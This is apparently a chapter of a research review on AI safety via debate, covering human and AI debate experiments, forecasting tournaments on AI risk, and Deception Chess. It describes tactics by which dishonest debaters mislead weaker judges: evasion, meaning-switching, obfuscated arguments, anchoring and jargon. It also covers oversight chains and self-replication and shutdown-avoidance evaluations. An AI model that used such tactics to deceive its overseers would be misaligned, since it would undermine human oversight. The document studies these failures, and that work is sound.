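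Prediction markets moved more on who would win the debate than on where the virus came from. Bettors on the debate's outcome initially gave Wilf's side a 70 percent chance of winning, then moved strongly towards Miller as the videos appeared. In a separate market on the virus's origin, the estimate for a lab leak fell only from about 70 to 60 percent. Many bettors in the second market may not have watched the debate, but some may have decided that Miller was the better debater without deciding that he was right.

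### Forecasters who argued for months

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together people who disagreed about whether humanity might soon destroy itself. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war estimated a range of risks up to the year 2100. The tournament had four stages:

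1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants discussed them in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart.
3. The organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams.
4. Each mixed team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

The organisers offered rewards for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for the long-term forecasts, so they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. A participant could therefore earn money by understanding the other side without agreeing with it.

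After months of argument and millions of words, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Karger and colleagues found that forecasts converged little during the tournament and that the largest disagreement was about AI. They could not explain why people with good reasons to listen to each other had changed their forecasts so little.

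The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried a smaller and more intensive exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It lasted about two months and involved 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Each participant spent about 25 to 100 hours on it. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

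Part of the task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics and the worried both accepted this test, as Shapley and Curtis had both accepted one in 1920, but the researchers calculated that the two groups expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of their roughly 20-point gap.

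In 2025 the institute scored some of the tournament's shorter forecasts. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6 percent.

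On these questions, a superforecaster who moved towards the experts would have become more accurate. This does not show that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon solve hard mathematics problems and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a layperson could not use these track records to decide which long-term forecast to believe.

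### Answering a science denier

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied shorter exchanges in which one side was clearly wrong. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019) reports their six experiments, with 1,773 participants. Participants stated their attitudes to something scientists recommend, such as vaccination, and whether they intended to do it. They then followed a discussion in which a science denier attacked the recommendation, and answered the same questions again.

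In some versions, an advocate for science corrected the denier's facts. If the denier said that vaccines were unsafe, for instance, the advocate described their safety record. In other versions, the advocate exposed the denier's technique, for example by pointing out that no medical product can meet a demand for 100 percent safety. Some participants received both kinds of reply, and others received neither.

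Schmid and Betsch pooled the six experiments and found that attitudes and intentions suffered most when the denier went unanswered. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's technique each reduced the damage, but doing both worked no better than doing one. They found no sign that a reply backfired, even among groups they expected to be resistant, such as American conservatives. Because replies mostly limited the damage, people who heard a denier and a good reply were not necessarily better off than if they had heard neither.

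In these experiments, unlike in the Rootclaim debate, the correct direction of belief change is known. However, the researchers wrote the replies for the side that was correct. A denier can also accuse a scientist of making impossible demands or choosing convenient evidence, and a listener may be unable to tell whether the accusation is fair. Schmid and Betsch show that a true reply can protect an audience from a false argument. They did not test whether the same audience would resist an equally polished false reply to a true argument, which a dishonest debater would supply.

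### Did they understand each other?

The people who argued longest changed their beliefs least, but probably not because of the time they spent. Schmid and Betsch's participants heard a brief discussion and had no public position to defend. The superforecasters and experts had thought about forecasting or AI for years, and many had firm opinions before they met. Alexander and Wilf heard the same arguments in the Rootclaim debate. Alexander started undecided and moved 40 points, while Wilf, who had built the method and staked money on it, did not change his view.

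One explanation for the lack of movement is that the two sides never really understood each other. Wilf believes this about his own debate. He says his analysis of the market is close to a mathematical proof, and that anyone who works through it will accept it. Alexander's record of their discussions fits this only partly. After many emails, Alexander cut his ratio for the market from 10,000 to 500. He divided it by four because a natural outbreak might well have started elsewhere in Wuhan, and by another five out of respect for Wilf's confidence. So he had understood and accepted at least one of Wilf's points, but still thought the market was strong evidence. He also admitted that he did not fully understand why Wilf was so sure.

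The evidence that the two sides understood each other is better for the AI forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The two groups also expected fairly similar events by 2030. They differed more about the following decades, and about how much evidence people should require before considering an unprecedented catastrophe likely. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, close to the other group's 40 percent.

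An accurate summary can still leave out much of what convinces an expert. Barnes and Christiano found that honest debaters struggled to break intuitions built up over years into steps a layperson could check, and an AI researcher may have the same difficulty explaining their views to a superforecaster. But the participants had many hours to ask questions, and they could identify where they disagreed. More likely, most of them understood the main arguments but weighed them differently.

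Debate as a method of oversight needs a judge who can be persuaded, but it doesn't require either debater to change their mind. Neither of the forecasting projects had such a judge. An undecided listener to the same arguments about AI might have changed their view a lot, as Alexander did on COVID-19, but nobody could have checked yet whether the new view was more accurate.

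## Experiments with human experts advising weaker judges

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether laypeople could tell which of two debaters was honest when both debaters knew more physics than they did. The team used physics puzzles, which have answers that researchers can look up, unlike forecasts for the year 2100. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers.

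### Physics debates at OpenAI

One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a worse one. The judge had to say which answer was right. The team also tried testing an information gap, with questions about a text that only the debaters could read. It settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, which test an expertise gap instead, because they depend on concepts that confuse the judge.

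The team struggled to find questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with little mathematics and no single decisive argument. A question about Slinky springs caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Other questions turned out to have a reasonable case for a second answer. Barnes and Christiano also describe a screening test for judges, which accepted people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

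At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with how well they answered unaided and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The team dropped this plan partly because online workers tended to rush. It then recruited better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

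The team then aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have an advantage clear enough for the participants to feel. The high target also let them revise the rules faster than they could have with statistical comparisons. But their account gives no success rate for any version of the rules, so nobody can tell how far the debates fell short or how much each change helped. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work.

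### How the dishonest debater won

Dishonest debaters often won by evading questions. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what varying density meant, and added a new question to change the subject. Judges found it hard to remember which objections were still unanswered, and both sides often repeated their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the disagreement. A judge who only counted replies would have missed the evasion, the same weakness Grundmann saw in Goldman's test of dialectical superiority.

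Another tactic was to control how the judge thought about the problem. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. If this argument was persuasive, the honest debater spent the debate attacking it and never got to build a case. Barnes and colleagues thought the honest side did worse in these debates than when it made the main argument.

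Dishonest debaters also changed what their words meant. In the iceberg puzzle, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The argument sounds plausible because "the iceberg" can mean two things:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
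|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air bubble | No | Yes |

Neither meaning of "the iceberg" supports the whole argument, but the dishonest debater could switch between them. He could say it meant only the ice when the honest debater challenged the increase in displacement, and the ice and the air when the honest debater challenged the spill. The honest debater could not reliably explain this switch to a judge in 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues considered volume and displacement fairly easy concepts, and expected ambiguity to cause much more trouble with less familiar ones.

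Barnes told Filan that someone listening to two physicists who each claim to see a flaw in the other's argument doesn't know which flaw to look into. More careful reading would not have solved this problem. The physicists do know which flaw to look into, so the team tried to design rules that would use their knowledge.

### Recursion and cross-examination

The first fix was to structure the debate. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round covered only one disputed claim, and the process repeated until the dispute was small enough for the judge to rule on. The judge's ruling on the final round decided the whole debate. The team called this recursion, and it is a practical version of the halving procedure in the formal models. It makes evasion harder because a debater can't change the subject.

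If debaters could freely choose which claim to pursue, a dishonest debater would keep picking pointless questions until the debate ended in a draw. Later rules therefore required debaters to give up a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest debater would win those points back by following a real mistake to its source and winning the debate, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would keep losing points because there was no mistake to find.

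Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a claim taken out of its argument loses context that helped make its meaning clear. The team responded by letting debaters cross-examine copies of their opponents. The organisers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

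In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy whether "displacement" referred to the ice and air or only to the ice. The next move depends on the answer:

- If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
- If the copy says the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- If the copy gives different answers on different occasions, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.
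- If the copy refuses to give a clear answer, the honest debater shows the judge that instead.

The rules allowed a debater to repeat a question about ten times. A copy that chose between the two meanings at random would give the same answer all ten times only about once in 500 attempts.

Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so the human debaters needed a substitute for copying. If a debater gave an unexpected answer in cross-examination, the opponent could go back to an earlier point in the debate and make different choices. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. The team also designed a version with two debaters on each side, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers questions without knowing what has happened since. The team had not tested this version when it published its account.

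Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. In their update a year later, Barnes and Christiano listed it as the solution to ambiguity and structured debate as the solution to evasion. The people who designed the rules made these judgments, and the human debaters could only imitate cross-examining copies of a debater. The judgments are still some evidence, because the team was looking for failures and was willing to report them.

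One failure occurred when Barnes played both sides in a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. The dishonest side argued that one jet would go farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was confident that the jets would go equally far if no energy was lost to friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the honest side could not say which step of the dishonest argument was mistaken. Neither recursion nor cross-examination helps an honest debater who can't find the flaw. Obfuscated arguments of this kind led the team to look for other approaches.

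Even when the rules work, the judge may not learn much physics. Barnes told Filan that someone reading a transcript would not necessarily see why the winning answer was correct, only that it was correct if all the unchallenged claims were true. The judge has to trust that the opponent would have challenged a false claim, which depends on the opponent's skill and on whether the rules reward such challenges.

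### Deception Chess

Chess is convenient for studying expertise gaps because players have numerical ratings, and researchers can check advice afterwards using computer programs that play far better than any human. In 2023, an online writer called Zane organised two games in which a weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players. Two of the advisers wanted the player to lose, and the player did not know which one was honest.

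*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, had a rating equivalent to roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated the computer opponent's real strength at 1200 to 1300. By the usual rating formula, Alex, about 400 points weaker than the computer, would be expected to score about 9 percent playing alone, counting a draw as half a win, and an adviser, about 300 points stronger than the computer, would be expected to score about 85 percent. Alex won after about two and a half hours.

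However, Alex put 70 percent on the wrong adviser, Aphyer, being honest. Aphyer had planned to build trust with mostly good advice and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly from about the 25th move that Aphyer never got the chance.

Aphyer even helped Alex by accident. On the 21st move, Zane recommended an active square for the queen. Aphyer warned that the queen might get trapped there and suggested that Zane was plotting against Alex. Aphyer had made up the danger, but computer analysis later showed that it was real. Alex followed Aphyer's advice, avoided a move that could have lost the game, and trusted Aphyer more.

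Alex could win without knowing whom to trust by judging the moves instead of the advisers. Many suggested moves looked good to Alex once someone had mentioned them, although Alex would not have thought of them alone. This fits Levy's point that choosing between answers takes less expertise than finding one. Alex also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, which made sense in this game because one adviser was always honest.

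In the second game, Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, had advisers rated about 1900 on the website Chess.com. The computer opponent was officially rated 1400, which again overstated its strength. On the 22nd move, a dishonest adviser, Blake Young, suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser, Conor Bekaert, insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The group was short of time, and Thibodeaux captured the rook at once. The computer took Thibodeaux's queen on the next move and won by checkmate eleven moves later.

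Afterwards, Thibodeaux was sure that Young had been lying. After learning that there had been two liars, Thibodeaux also identified the second, with 90 percent confidence. Thibodeaux therefore lost the game but identified the honest adviser, which the winning player did not do. However, Thibodeaux may have become sure only after losing the queen, when it was too late to help much.

The decisive mistake is poor evidence that the wider gap in skill caused the loss. A beginner can understand that losing a queen to win a rook is a bad trade, and Bekaert could have pointed out the threatened queen with more time. The two games also differed in the player, the advisers and the opponent. Confusion about chess notation led Thibodeaux to play at least one move that the advisers had not suggested. The liars' job was also harder because the weak computer opponents did not set traps, so the liars had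 to talk the player into a blunder.

Readers disagreed about whether the confusion and time pressure spoiled the test. One argued that the test should include them, because people who rely on advice from AI systems will also misunderstand things and run short of time, and a good adviser has to prevent the resulting mistakes. Another replied that a beginner who kept mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. The first answered that people today may understand the skills needed to control a superintelligent AI about as well as someone's grandmother understands programming. Zane agreed that the time limit was part of the design, but still thought that confusion about the rules of chess was not a good model of the real problem.

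Each side is right about a different question. An experimenter who wants to know how well beginners do with a mixture of good and bad advice should leave the confusion in. Measuring how much harm the liars do requires a comparison with games in which all three advisers are honest, and neither of the two games Zane organised was of this kind.

### Willis's chess positions

Another participant in these discussions, Richard Willis, tried a simpler test with single positions, so readers could not learn whom to trust from how earlier advice had turned out. Willis wrote a debate between two imaginary AI advisers, one of them deceptive, who recommended different moves, and asked readers which move they would play.

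Of five readers who explained their answers to the first position, three preferred the weaker move, including the strongest player, who was rated 2100 and was better at chess than Willis. One of the other two chose correctly mainly because the move looked like something a computer would find, not because of the arguments. The other, rated about 1400, was suspicious of the deceptive adviser for not discussing all of the opponent's possible replies. Willis conceded that the position was a poor choice because both moves were reasonable, so picking the wrong one was not much of a mistake.

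The second position was a better test, because one move gave White an advantage worth about two pawns and the other a disadvantage of about the same size. Readers could also question the advisers, and Willis answered for both. A reader rated about 1450 asked several detailed questions and pretended to have decided on a different move to see how each adviser reacted. This reader ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive adviser, and later called that overconfident. The reader rated about 1400 leaned towards the truthful adviser here as well.

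The advisers answered only questions addressed to them and could not respond to each other. The truthful adviser never mentioned the reply that refuted the bad move because the reader never asked about it. In a debate, the truthful adviser would have had a strong reason to bring it up. The failure is therefore better evidence about a weak player questioning two separate advisers than about debate.

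### Debates about a story

Larger experiments used reading comprehension, which requires no expert knowledge, so participants are much easier to find. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for a right or wrong answer to questions about them, with up to three short quotations per argument. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge believed them, and it was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend.

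The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer was tempting both to people who had skimmed the story and to people who had read it properly. On these questions, accuracy was 68 percent with the story alone and 73 percent with the quotations, and adding the arguments did not improve it further (72 percent). Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer.

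The writers had not responded to each other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The group selected the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per decision and let them abstain. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 75 percent of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the arguments still made no clear difference.

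Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. The judge could extend a debate for as many rounds as they wanted, with a small deduction from their score. Judges began nearly all the debates with close to 50 percent confidence in either answer. They were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after a consultancy. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

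| Study | Could the judge look at the story? | What the comparison group had | Correct in the comparison group | Correct with both sides' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn (about half of the questions) | For 90 seconds | Story and quotations | 73% | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | For up to five minutes | Story and quotations | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | No | One consultant, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |

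The results are compatible because the comparison groups were different. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who saw only the quotations, while Michael and colleagues compared two opposing experts with one unreliable expert. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw only the quotations, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments contributed to the 84 percent accuracy. Debate's advantage over consultancy did not come from showing judges more of the story, since debaters revealed 3.5 percent of it on average and consultants 5.8 percent. Quotations chosen by both sides may be more useful than a larger selection chosen by one.

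The comparison between debate and consultancy also has weaknesses. It rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The team introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the two conditions differed in who took part and how experienced they were.

The judges' mistakes show that this experiment tested an information gap. The reported percentages imply about 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies and about 24 in debates. In 13 of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent can fix this by quoting the missing passage, as in Milgrom and Roberts' model. In 11 of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, and in six the judge had stopped after a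 single round.

The iceberg debates, by contrast, had no missing sentence to quote. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only "a limited notion of expertise gap" and that the result might not hold for larger gaps in knowledge or differences in reasoning skill.

### What changes as the gap widens

When a judge knows much less than the debaters, the argument tends to move away from details and towards general principles. Alex's advisers could discuss particular sequences of moves, but Thibodeaux's could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they had to talk about strategy in general terms. Bekaert found it harder than the liars did to justify advice that way. Willis had the same problem when writing the debates. There were too many possible sequences of moves for the judge to follow, but a liar could appeal to general principles about as well as an honest adviser.

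Judges may also be unable to tell which arguments are suspicious in an unfamiliar field. Barnes told Filan that a strange argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her because she knew that arguments from energy are usually simpler. She said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looked like.

Good advice can look suspicious. Near the end of the first chess game, Zane recommended a sacrifice that led to a simple win, but Alex and the other advisers distrusted it. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending moves that look like tricks. One reader suggested that the adviser could name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious and offer a safer alternative. This would protect the player from some bad advice, but the player would lose part of the benefit of having an expert.

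These effects are plausible, but hardly anyone has measured them. Michael and colleagues came closest when they repeated their experiment with the AI model GPT-4 in place of the human experts. GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the humans and much worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were more accurate with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84 versus 78 percent), but less accurate in consultancy (74 versus 80 percent). The researchers took this as a sign that debate becomes more useful as the experts become more skilled. However, these differences were not large enough to rule out chance, and the judges' main disadvantage was still that they could not see the story.

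A direct test would keep the questions and debaters the same and vary only how much the judge knows. Chess would suit this well, since researchers could recruit judges at several rating levels and use a computer to check the answers. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 75 percent success rate from a 60 percent one, they would need about 150 independent judgments at each level. The chess evidence so far consists of two games and a few readers' answers, and the OpenAI team did not report how often its physics judges were right.

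## Experiments with AI debaters and lay judges

AI debaters make larger experiments affordable. A language model can write hundreds of debates in the time two people need for one, so researchers can spend most of their money on judges.

The early experiments mostly tested judges who had less information than the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of science fiction stories as Michael and colleagues and also hid them from the judge. Two copies of an AI model argued for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent with no help. AI judges scored 76, 54 and 48 percent in the same conditions.

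Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when the honest side can quote the text.

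Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that the benefit mostly disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Carro and colleagues note that accuracy in that study could even fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

To create an expertise gap, Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part. They first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, read what one or two AI advisers said, and chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

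In one debate, the true statement was that a United States ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembered Concorde could have settled this debate at once. The debaters had the advantage of knowing more facts, and that gap is easier to close than a gap in understanding physics.

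| What people read or did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% |

The debate group started ten points below the single-adviser group, mostly because of the people who held the false general belief. Among them, 20 percent of the debate group began with the right specific answer, compared with 37.5 percent of the adviser group. People with the true general belief started almost level, at 61.7 percent in the debate group and 60.4 percent in the adviser group, so comparing them is fairer. They finished at 70.2 percent after a debate and 58.3 percent after hearing one adviser, a 12-point difference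 in favour of debate. But each of these subgroups had fewer than 50 people, so chance could easily produce such a difference.

The answers people changed are better evidence that debate moved them towards the truth. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who began wrong switched to the right answer (35 percent), while 4 of the 38 who began right switched to the wrong one (11 percent). Chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 100. If debate only made people doubt themselves, the two rates should have been about the same. With a single adviser they were, as 18 of 41 people abandoned a right answer (44 percent) and 16 of 39 abandoned a wrong one (41 percent).

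They did not improve very much. At the end, 53 of 92 people (57.6 percent) were right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people improved than that they ended up better than chance. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44.4 percent, so more than half were still wrong.

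A single adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate group.

A judge might learn that one statement is false without learning anything else about the subject. To test this, Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate and then answer a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners once flew should find it easier to believe that one crashed on a commercial flight in 2000. These people scored 58.4 percent, too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing. The researchers concluded that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the score was close to the 57.6 percent for the original question. But with groups this small, the true difference could be from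 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Another weakness is that no specialists checked the statements, which the researchers wrote from reliable sources such as NASA's material on black holes.

### Juries of people and models

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8 percent before and 65.3 percent after, the highest score in the experiment.

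Weighting votes by confidence gave the right final answer in only two more groups out of 72. Voting worked about as well as the jury theorems predict. Across the experiments that supplied the votes, people were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63 percent of the time. There was some reason to weight votes by confidence, since in a slightly different sample, people who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone.

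In one version, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, but this did not help. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In Salerno and colleagues' mock trials, deliberation did help jurors once a lawyer had exposed the flaws in a study, perhaps because they had up to half an hour and a specific flaw to discuss.

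AI juries behaved as the theory of shared errors would suggest. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief, then had them discuss the debates in panels. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven that mixed different models and personalities, but lowered it from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of one model. In panels of three copies, judges tended to conform, changing their answer 25 percent of the time when they were in the minority and 8 percent when they were in the majority. Requiring the copies to agree made their verdicts worse.

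### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

People may be harder to correct on a subject they already care about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played all the debaters and advisers, and judges could question it over three rounds. It also had reference sources to cite, so part of its advantage was access to evidence.

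| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Mainstream judges finished 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser, while sceptics finished 4.7 points higher. Rahman and colleagues highlight this as a larger benefit for mainstream judges, but about half of the 15.2-point gap comes from mainstream judges getting worse after consultancy. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap could be due to chance.

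The sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about correcting false beliefs. Many of the claims were narrow, such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones, and a person's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted how they would judge them. Carro and colleagues chose specific statements that people with the false general belief would tend to get wrong, so their experiment is a harder test.

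Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between how confident they were and whether they were right. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Someone who reported 50 percent confidence every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

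Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 percent after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges and 69.8 percent for AI judges without such a role. The AI judges' scores are hard to compare with people's because the models' training data may have included the facts.

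### Rhetoric and speaking order

Debaters trained to win may learn tricks that have nothing to do with the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tricks on 369 people. Each person read a debate between two AI systems about who committed the crime in a detective story. One system accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both could use all the evidence in the story, but neither could invent any.

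In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical tactic in its argument and rebuttal:

- It anchored the judge on information that it had presented early.
- It padded its case with more words.
- It used logical fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's argument.
- It used technical or legal jargon that added nothing.

The side that spoke first won 67 percent of the votes when it used a tactic and 50 percent when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues estimate that the tactics shifted votes towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). Separate estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was large enough to rule out chance.

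The researchers had selected these manipulations for their effectiveness. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers used it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulating side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect is therefore probably larger than ordinary padding or jargon would produce. But training a debater also selects for whatever wins, and it can try far more versions.

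The tactics helped honest and dishonest sides alike, so both debaters would have a reason to learn them in training, and the effects might partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used a tactic. Most people failed to identify the manipulating side, but the 88 who did voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the honest side always went first in two and second in the other two. The 22-point difference could therefore come from speaking order, or from two of the stories being easy and the other two misleading. Some stories probably were misleading, because the researchers chose the innocent suspect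 whom readers of each story had found most suspicious.

An advantage for the first speaker would also contradict earlier work by Carro and colleagues, which suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. For that reason, they later had their debaters write at the same time. Simultaneous statements are an easy precaution either way, as is showing the same debate in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others.

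The detective stories involve no expertise gap. A reader can understand an alibi as well as the debaters can, and lacks only the parts of the story that neither side mentions. Still, about half of the verdicts were wrong. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Physical evidence might be a better guide, or better judges might look for it. Jargon could be more effective in a dispute about real science, where a layperson has more trouble seeing that it adds nothing, but we can't tell from this experiment.

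### Widening the gap between models

Researchers can vary the gap between debaters and judge more easily when the judge is an AI model, because they can choose from models of many different abilities. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran debates with models whose ratings differed by up to 274 points. The ratings work like those in chess and come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

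More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, and more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could keep up with very persuasive debaters. However, the same model argued both sides of each debate. A stronger model is better at both lying and exposing lies, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The result doesn't show that a strong liar would fail against a weaker honest opponent.

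Engels and colleagues then used these trends to predict how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time and that three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden malicious code, would succeed between 9 and 14 percent of the time. The estimate for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks one of two debaters at random succeeds half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate does not show that it works better.

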